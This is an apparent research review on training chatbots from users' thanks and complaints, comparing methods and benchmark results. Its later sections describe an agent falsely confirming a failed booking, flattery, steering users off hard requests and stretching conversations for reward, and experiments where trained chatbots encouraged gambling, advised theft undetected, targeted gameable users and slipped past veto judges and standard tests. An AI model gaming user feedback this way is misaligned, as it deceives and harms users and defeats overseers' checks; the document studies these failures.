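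The estimate of satisfaction only determines what the chatbot does with the user's words, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for cheering the user up. A mistaken estimate can still do damage, for instance if the chatbot imitates someone who was being sarcastic, but training doesn't reward the chatbot for causing such mistakes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a more general method in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat praise as a choice that reveals something about what the person wants. In their account, people judge an agent against what they expected of it. If $r$ is how much the person values a result, the chance that they praise the agent and don't punish it is

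$$P(\text{praise}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\text{result})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{result})} + e^{\beta r(\text{expected})}}$$

where $\beta$ now stands for how reliably the person's feedback follows their preferences. This is the same curve that developers fit to annotators' comparisons, with the person's expectation in place of the second reply. A result that merely meets expectations gets praise half the time, so praise should become less common as people come to expect more, which is one possible reason for the fall in Cobot's rewards.

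The agent uses the formula in reverse to infer what the person wants, giving more weight to possible goals that would make the observed praise likely. Ho and colleagues describe a learner of this kind for their virtual dogs, and loops do not cause it problems.

Suppose the dog thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to go into the house or to pace up and down the path. An owner who wants it in the house would praise a step forward 90% of the time and a step back 10% of the time. An owner who wants it to pace would praise either step 90% of the time. The dog steps forward and gets praise, then steps back and gets none. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the owner wants it in the house and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the owner wants it to pace. The dog should now think the house is nine times as likely, and go in. A dog that maximizes praise would have stayed outside forever, given the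 same feedback.

The method depends on correctly modeling why people give praise. The formula leaves out silence, by far the most common reaction to a chatbot, so a developer would have to model that too. And if people thank a chatbot almost as readily for wrong answers as for right ones, their thanks should barely raise its confidence in an answer. If users thank it for 90% of right answers about notice periods and 85% of wrong ones, a tenant's thanks should raise the probability it assigns to "thirty days" from 50% to only about 51%. To find those two percentages, someone has to check a sample of the answers against the leases.

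## Do language models improve when trained on users' follow-up messages?

Language models improve on some tests when developers train them on users' follow-up messages, but many of the gains are small. The best evidence is for training on corrections, not thanks. The results depend heavily on how much of the message a method uses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to answer YES or NO to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only". The answer was right, but it was in the wrong format. Another user might have ignored the extra words and typed "Thanks!" The crudest training methods turn either message into a number, while the most precise use the objection to identify which words in the reply caused it.

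### Scoring keywords

The simplest method scores a follow-up message by looking for particular words. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, used it to help an assistant remember how each person likes to work. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise the score by up to 1 point, and words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower it by 1 point. If the follow-up message is on a different topic from the user's previous one, the software shrinks the score.

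A follow-up of "Thanks!" can therefore get the highest score regardless of what the reply said. A keyword list would miss the complaint "I said YES or NO only", which contains none of the paper's example words, unless the list happened to include a phrase such as "I said".

The score leaves the language model itself unchanged. The assistant keeps notes on each user's preferences, such as using Python for code, and gives the model the three most suitable ones with each request. A good score makes the assistant more likely to pick similar notes for that user again. Because the notes may not have caused a bad reply, the software also adjusts how much each score counts. When a user complains, 90% of the score counts against the choice of notes if none were relevant to the request, but only 20% does if they were relevant, since the model probably made the mistake on its own.

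Hao and colleagues tested the assistant on maths and programming tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions. It completed 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% for the same model with no memory. The main benefit was that users wrote about 17% less. An assistant with the same notes but no learning from scores completed 52.0% of tasks and ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions, compared with 26.4% for the assistant that learned from scores.

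This is a fairly safe use for such a crude score, because a mistake only gives the model a less useful note. If a developer trained the model on the same score, a mistake could change how it answers everyone. The simulated users were language models instructed to enforce their preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the score works with people who say "thanks" out of habit.

### Copying praised replies

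A developer can also train the model to imitate replies that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with 8,448 praised replies and three models that had learned to continue text but not to answer requests. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers from before and after training. The trained versions won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons.

Most of that gain probably came from learning to chat in general. The largest model did nearly as well when the researchers trained it on the same number of randomly chosen replies.

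| Judge | Wins after training on random replies | Wins after training on praised replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% |
| Eurus reward model | 64% | 70% |
| FsfairX reward model | 68% | 72% |

All three judges favoured the praised replies, so the praise did carry some information, but it was worth only 3 to 6 points.

The researchers then added replies that users had complained about. They used KTO, a method that makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely, without needing two replies to the same request. This raised the win rates by another 1 to 4 points.

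Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried KTO on two models: Vicuna, which was already a chatbot, and a version of Mistral that performed poorly as one. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

| Model and test | Before training | After training on LMSYS feedback | After training on WildChat feedback |
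|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, in one case by a lot, but Vicuna barely changed on the easy test and got worse on the hard one. This fits the earlier result with random replies. A model that can't yet hold a conversation can learn from almost any decent chat, but it has much less to gain once it can.

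Imitation can even make a good model worse, because the logged replies often come from older models. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a recent model, Qwen3-4B, to copy replies from a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares its answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. They copied every reply in the collection, and copying only the praised ones might have done less harm. But a reply that pleased someone in 2023 may still be worse than what a newer model would write on its own.

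These methods use only whether a user's message is positive or negative, so the model gets no information about which part of its reply to change. "Thanks!" makes the whole reply before it more likely, including any mistake the user missed. If a user responds to "YES, water is wet" with "I said YES or NO only", KTO makes the whole reply less likely, including the correct "YES".

### Rewriting criticised replies

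A developer can use the content of a complaint by having a language model write the reply that the user should have received. In the system that *WildFeedback* describes, GPT-4 searches conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, summarizes what the user wanted, and writes a new reply using that summary as instructions. Because some users want harmful things, GPT-4 is also instructed to make the reply safe.

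For the question about water, GPT-4 might identify that the user wants a one-word answer and write "YES". Training then uses the old and new replies as a pair, making the new one more likely relative to the old one. A bare "Thanks!" is of little use here because it doesn't indicate anything for GPT-4 to fix.

The researchers made 20,281 pairs and trained three models on them. They also made a second version of the pairs, in which each model wrote its own replies with and without the summary of the user's wishes. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a collection of requests with no user feedback, for which GPT-4 picked the better replies. The table gives length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

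| | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4's replies, with user feedback | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4's replies, no user feedback | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| The model's own replies, with user feedback | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |
| The model's own replies, no user feedback | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |

Training on user feedback raised every score by at least 4 points, but training without it produced most of the same gain. The model trained with feedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher in five of the six comparisons and 1.2 points lower in the other. These differences may not be due to the users' complaints, because the two training sets contain different requests. Jin and colleagues also train on pairs made by rewriting replies that users criticised.

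In a cleaner test, Liu and colleagues took requests where the user had complained about the first reply. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the request and once given the old reply and the complaint as well. They then trained Vicuna and Mistral to imitate one set of answers or the other.

| Model and source of the chats | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
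|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered the score every time, once by 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write WildBench's long requests say exactly what they want, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow such instructions less closely.

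A rewritten reply can also contain things the model had no way of knowing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The rewritten reply is a vegan recipe, but the model is trained to produce it from the first request alone, so it may learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Similarly, the message "no, my lease says sixty" could teach a model to tell every tenant to give sixty days' notice. When the researchers had a model check complaints from real chats, it judged that only 47.9% contained a lesson that applied to everyone asking the same question.

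### Predicting the user's reaction

Copying and rewriting produce a fixed set of replies to learn from, while a reward model can also score replies that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model called WildReward on about 186,000 replies from WildChat, after the language model gpt-oss-120b had sorted users' reactions to those replies into four levels.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
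|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the reply | "You didn't answer my question." |
| 2 | Points out an error | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| 3 | Builds on the reply with interest | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Shows satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The four levels have an order, so Peng and colleagues trained the model to answer three yes-or-no questions about each reply. Will the user's reaction be above level 1, above level 2, and above level 3? The reward is

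$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the conversation with the reply and $y$ is the level of the reaction. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the reward is 2.7.

WildReward would normally put a reply at level 4, the highest, if the user responds "Thanks!" If a model replies "YES, water is wet" and the user responds "I said YES or NO only", the reply would go in level 2 because it missed an instruction. That is still above a reply that the user rejected outright. These levels give more detail than a good or bad label, but WildReward still doesn't learn from a single message which words caused the trouble.

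Some of the labels may not reflect users' opinions. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the reply good or bad based on its own assessment of the reply's quality. WildReward may therefore have learned partly from that model's assessments.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained mostly on large sets of paired comparisons. Each test measures how often a model picks the better of two replies, except the test of correct answers, where it chooses from a larger set.

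| Test | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward came first on the two tests where one might expect a model trained on users' reactions to do badly. One of these, the hard part of RM-Bench, checks whether a reward model can ignore length and style and choose the accurate answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does well there because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. Another possible reason is that they built WildReward on Qwen3, a newer language model than the ones its rivals are built on.

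The team also used WildReward to improve a chatbot. They had Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, write eight replies to each of about 20,000 requests, then trained it to prefer the reply WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when one of the older reward models scored the replies. Some of the improvement was on questions with definite answers, such as school mathematics problems, where its score rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. When the team chose all the pairs of replies before training began, the average reached only 58.6, perhaps because the model's writing changed during training and no longer matched those replies.

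### How 572 labels changed the treatment of refusals

Peng and colleagues trained a smaller version of WildReward with and without correcting the 572 labels that came from complaints about justified refusals, to measure the correction's effect. They tested both versions on harmful requests, where a refusal is the better reply, and on harmless requests, where an answer is better.

| Training data | Prefers the refusal to a harmful request | Prefers the answer to a harmless request |
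|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model preferred answering to refusing for 97% of harmless requests, but also for 71.5% of harmful ones. A chatbot trained on it would learn to comply with many harmful requests. The correction fixed most of the errors on harmful requests, but it also made the model prefer refusing 28% of harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, accuracy rises from 63% to 81%. Most real requests are harmless, though, so a chatbot trained on the corrected version might annoy many people with needless refusals.

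Just 572 labels out of 186,000 could matter so much because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat replies they sampled. At that rate, the training data would contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the 572 corrected ones would be at least 30% of them. A small number of unfair complaints can determine what a model learns about a situation if the data has few other examples of it. An overall error rate of 0.3% looks harmless, so developers who want to check for this problem need to count errors within each kind of request.

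### Finding the words at fault

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message without turning it into a score or having another model write a better reply. Their method, self-distillation, compares a model with itself. The model first calculates how likely it was to write each word of its reply. It then repeats the calculation with the user's follow-up message added to the request, along with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The training signal for each word is

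$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $o$ the follow-up message, $y_i$ the word (strictly, a word or part of one), and $y_{<i}$ the words before it. Training makes a word more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model had a 60% chance of following "YES" with a comma and more words. Given the follow-up "I said YES or NO only", that chance drops to 3%, so the signal for the comma is $\ln(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3.0. The chance of starting with "YES" might rise from 80% to 85%, which gives a signal of about +0.06. Training would then discourage the extra words and barely affect the right answer, whereas KTO would discourage both.

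When a follow-up message has nothing to do with the reply, the signal is close to zero. The researchers give the example of a user who gets help with an email and then asks for 27 times 4. They occasionally saw a weak positive signal in such cases, as if changing the subject were mild approval. "Thanks!" alone contains no instruction, so it should have little effect on most words. But if the model treats the thanks as confirmation that its answer was right, the signal will be positive, and in the tenant example it would reinforce "thirty days". The researchers say positive reactions can produce a strong signal, but they don't measure the effect of thanks separately.

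They also argue that, under idealized assumptions, the method increases the reward the user has in mind. One assumption is that a model that has seen the follow-up message behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)$$

where $p(o \mid x, y)$ is the chance that the user writes $o$ after reply $y$. Taken literally, this gives the wrong result for the question about water. A user is far more likely to object to "YES, water is wet" than to "YES", so the objection should make the longer reply more probable. Bayes' rule works out which reply the user probably saw, but the method needs the reply the user wanted. It gets that from the instruction in the prompt, so the test results are better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

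Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 replies and follow-up messages from the *WildFeedback* collection. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B (SFT) | Olmo3-7B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
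| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose, but many by less than a point, which could be chance. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on a test that a language model judges. The choice of conversations also mattered. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose by 2.6 points after training on *WildFeedback*, a collection of conversations in which users gave feedback, mostly to express dissatisfaction. With randomly chosen conversations, it rose by 1.4 points, and the maths and coding score fell by 0.6.

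The method was much quicker at learning one person's taste. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed, the model adapted to the new preference. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so the experiment shows how fast a model can adapt to what someone likes but not whether its answers are useful. The researchers warn that people could exploit this fast adaptation to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

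### Do model judges miss the improvements?

Most of these results rely on a language model to judge which reply is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges are biased against feedback. If they are right, some methods that seemed to fail may have worked.

The dispute began with a result from Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini write new answers with and without seeing the user's complaint, then had a reward model compare them. On the LMSYS chats, answers written with the complaint won 19% of the time, or 48% when the reward model could also read the complaint. The complaints seemed to contain little that a good model couldn't work out by itself.

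Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this by putting errors into good answers. For example, they changed a database command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. They then asked two models to improve 2,000 altered answers, with or without a short message from a simulated user explaining the fix. They did the same with 1,000 real replies that had drawn complaints. A separate model checked whether each new version had dealt with the problem.

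The researchers also selected cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, and had a model judge compare the two versions. A good judge should always choose the fixed one.

| Replies and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
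| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

Feedback helped in every row, and it helped the weaker model most. But the judge often chose the version that still had the problem. With real complaints and the stronger model, it did so 62.8% of the time, and its other errors were ties.

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed in little besides a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It was less accurate after a model had rewritten both. The versions rewritten without feedback had more changes of style, such as new formatting, and the researchers think these distracted the judge. Models were also worse at judging problems they couldn't fix on their own. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right version in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of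 cases where it had needed feedback.

*WildFeedback* shows an earlier sign of the same problem. GPT-4 compared a LLaMA 3 model trained on user feedback with one trained on UltraFeedback, and preferred the first in 45.5% of comparisons and the second in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also had a list of what the user wanted, those figures were 50.8% and 38.0%.

The evidence is much stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. The researchers knew what was wrong in the planted errors, and human annotators agreed well with the model that checked the fixes (kappa 0.81). They agreed poorly with it on real complaints (kappa 0.24), so some of the replies counted as fixed probably weren't, and in those cases the judge may have been right to prefer the other version. The check on real complaints also measures whether the new reply did what the user said, which favors a model that has read the complaint,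 even if the user was mistaken.

The study also doesn't settle whether training on complaints works, because the researchers only had models revise replies, without training them. They expect the result to carry over to training. But Liu and colleagues' poor WildBench scores came from answers to new questions, where there was no complaint and so no fix for the judge to overlook. A judge's preference for polished answers might explain part of a 20-point drop, but the model might also have learned to make unwanted guesses.

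The gains are modest on tests with definite answers, which avoid the problem of relying on judges. For example, WildReward added 4 points on school mathematics, and self-distillation added 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval.

The experiment with planted errors also gives the clearest measure of how much a message's content adds beyond whether the message is positive or negative. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B messages with different amounts of detail.

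| What the simulated user wrote | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% |
| Only that the reply was wrong ("Nope.") | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% |

Knowing that something was wrong added about 10 points, and knowing the details added another 21. "Thanks!" is as short as "Nope." but gives a model even less information, since it doesn't indicate that there is a mistake to look for.

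The researchers had discarded all positive feedback, so their results support learning from corrections but are not evidence for or against learning from thanks. The most direct evidence that praise helps is still the 2024 experiment, in which training on praised replies beat training on random ones by 3 to 6 points. That experiment used models that had not yet learned to chat.

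## Could training on gratitude teach an agent to win thanks instead of helping?

An agent could learn to win thanks without helping, because training favours any reply that raises the reward. Solving the user's problem is one way to earn thanks, but an agent can also change what the user sees, for instance by hiding an error, or change what the user wants, for instance by talking them out of a difficult request. The developer's software records the same "thanks" each time. The agent doesn't need to plan to deceive. If its replies vary a little and the misleading ones earn more reward, training makes them more common.

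### A booking that failed

Suppose a chatbot's training reward is +1 for thanks, −1 for complaints and 0 for silence. A user asks it to book a hotel room, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The chatbot can report the failure or claim that the room is booked.

| Reply | Users who thank | Users who complain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, the booking failed" | 2% | 40% | −0.38 |
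| "Your room is booked" | 30% | 1% | +0.29 |

The lie scores 0.67 points higher than the truth, so a KL penalty like the one that subtracted 0.069 points for habitual goodbyes would not prevent it.

The user discovers the lie at the hotel desk, perhaps weeks after the developer has counted the reward. Counting it later would help, but many users would have to discover the lie by then. If all who discover it complain, and each complaint replaces the user's first reaction, honesty earns more reward than lying only when over 52% of users discover the lie before the count.

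Changing the subject also earns more reward than honesty. A reply such as "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" might draw neither thanks nor complaints, and its reward of 0 would be 0.38 points higher than the honest report's.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a similar case mathematically. Their agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the person judging it sees only a log. Training can teach the agent to hide error messages so that the judge overrates its work. If the judge instead distrusts a log with little detail, the agent can learn to add details that the judge would rather not read, to prove that it succeeded.

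### Seven ways to earn thanks without helping more

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone | Ending replies with affection | Observed after training on users' reactions |
| Flattery | Praising a weak business plan | Observed after training on human judgments |
| Hiding failure | Confirming a booking that failed | Observed with simulated users |
| Easy promises | "I'll remind you next week", with no means of doing so | Predicted |
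| Asking for thanks | "If that helped, do tell me!" | Predicted |
| Steering users away from hard requests | Casting doubt on a trip after the booking fails | Observed with simulated users |
| Delaying departure when the reward penalises leaving | "You're leaving already?" | Behaviour observed, but its link to training only predicted |

The Meta AI chatbot that Han and colleagues trained to earn hearts took on a warmer tone and began to overuse "bye, sending love!" The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that sycophancy increases during training on human feedback, as the policy exploits the reward model's preference for agreement. An agent rewarded for the total thanks it gets in a conversation could also stretch out a task to collect more thanks, like the simulated dog that never went through the door.

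Requests for thanks are much easier to detect than false confirmations, because a developer can find them by searching the logs. Finding a false confirmation requires comparing what the chatbot said with the booking system's records.

### An early argument about rewarding smiles

Researchers argued about this problem long before chatbots were useful. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted intelligent machines to value human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested first training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then rewarding more intelligent machines when people were happy and penalising them when people were unhappy. He warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number, since a machine that maximised the average might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

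Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in 2003 that a drug or huge numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy such a reward. Hibbard (2003) replied by email that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email that June, he also pointed to a newer design from 2004, in which the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with that idea.

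Yudkowsky answered that more intelligence would not solve the problem. The machine learns what counts as a smile from examples, and while it is weak it never makes a molecular smiley, so nobody can label one "not a smile". If it later counts one as a smile, it is applying the rule it learned, not the one its programmers intended. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* also argues that even a perfect smile detector would fail. The machine would seem to work well while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing people, but once it became powerful it could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

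In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. He wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and that this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

Better recognition, which Hibbard had relied on, does help against false signs of gratitude, because a good classifier can learn to ignore thanks that the agent asked for. But the hotel guest with a false confirmation is sincerely grateful, so even a perfect detector would register gratitude. The chatbot can exploit this without being superintelligent, as long as lying is easier than finding a room.

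### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn ways to win thanks without helping during ordinary training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained for safety, and gave it four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10.

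| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky step, such as starting to smoke | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers and urge the user on |
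| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each batch of 160 conversations, the team treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

The original chatbot behaved well except in some of the conversations about risky steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

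Honesty earned unusually little reward in two of the simulated settings. The booking tool failed every time, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking again. A real assistant could offer a different hotel and might earn thanks honestly. In the advice setting, users who took the risky step had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

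### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of simulated users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent.

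Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because each group gets the replies it rates highly.

The notes could have made the task too easy, so the team tried other hints, with half the users gameable. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

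Targeted harm is hard to find by sampling. If an agent misleads 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no problem. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity can miss it too. When Williams and colleagues ran these tests on their trained chatbots, the scores often barely changed, and they didn't change at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

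Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the team asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Why two safeguards helped only in part

The team first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

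The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge that could veto harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- a general instruction to look for harm
- a written list of principles
- a five-point harm scale with a low threshold
- a version that trained on the vetoed conversations as bad examples

Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

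The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge let this subtler behaviour through even though it had access to the booking error and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

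This matches the invented booking figures. A veto on the lie removes the reply worth +0.29, but the honest report still earns −0.38 and the change of subject earns 0. Changing the subject then has the highest reward, and it may be harder to recognise as a bad reply. Changing the rewards so that an honest report earns more would address the cause.

### Does the result hold beyond one small model and simulated users?

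Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one model. They defend their use of simulated users by arguing that only a small minority of real users need to give such feedback for the pattern to appear. They also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training made wrong answers more convincing to human judges.

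That defence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how often it would occur. The simulated users rated every conversation, and the team could pick those with the most extreme ratings. Real users give no feedback on most replies. If 2% of users are gameable and they express thanks for 1% of replies, as in the WildChat sample, about one reply in 5,000 would earn thanks from a gameable user, and many of those thanks would be for harmless help. The signal would be far weaker than in the experiment, though a service that sends 100 million replies a day would still collect 20,000 such thanks daily.

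The most thorough follow-up shows that the outcome depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted every setting except booking and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to others, and correlated this difference with model size. A correlation of −1 would mean that targeted harm always fell as models got larger, and +1 that it always rose.

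| Setting | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on a risky step | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Therapy talk and the advice setting are much alike, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find what reversed the effect. Telling the models they were therapy chatbots was enough to stop the larger ones from doing more harm. To get close to the therapy result, the researchers also had to describe vulnerable users explicitly and remove differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable. They are also better at noticing when a user is seeking approval, and at exploiting it.

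In therapy conversations, two models with seven billion parameters but no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not protect users. The researchers also found that a model's behaviour before training poorly predicted what it would learn.

Their training method may explain why some models stayed safe. It generated five replies to the same message and rewarded the better ones, so a model could only learn from replies it already tended to write. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best ten conversations out of 160, so a harmful reply that appeared in only one conversation could become a tenth of the good examples. They expected manipulation to emerge under any method, but these results suggest that the choice of method matters a good deal. A developer who searches millions of logged replies for the ones users liked best is also selecting rare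 extremes.

Models in the follow-up did not have to be harmful to earn high ratings from the simulated users. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both therapy talk and the advice setting, while refusals and warnings lowered it. Larger models in therapy talk often earned high ratings with little harm. But when the researchers compared estimates of user satisfaction from the model that played the users with those from a second model, they found poor agreement, which is a reason not to treat either model as a stand-in for people.

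In a related experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement rose, but so did deception, even when the models had instructions to be truthful. These follow-ups make it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one set-up. Their main weakness, like the original's, is that no real person's thanks or ratings supplied the reward. The models are also much smaller than today's leading chatbots, and the opposite effects of size make it hard to predict what those chatbots would learn.

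### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Real products already use some of the tactics that a penalty for leaving might teach. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations with each of six apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. They then said goodbye and checked whether the reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

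| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
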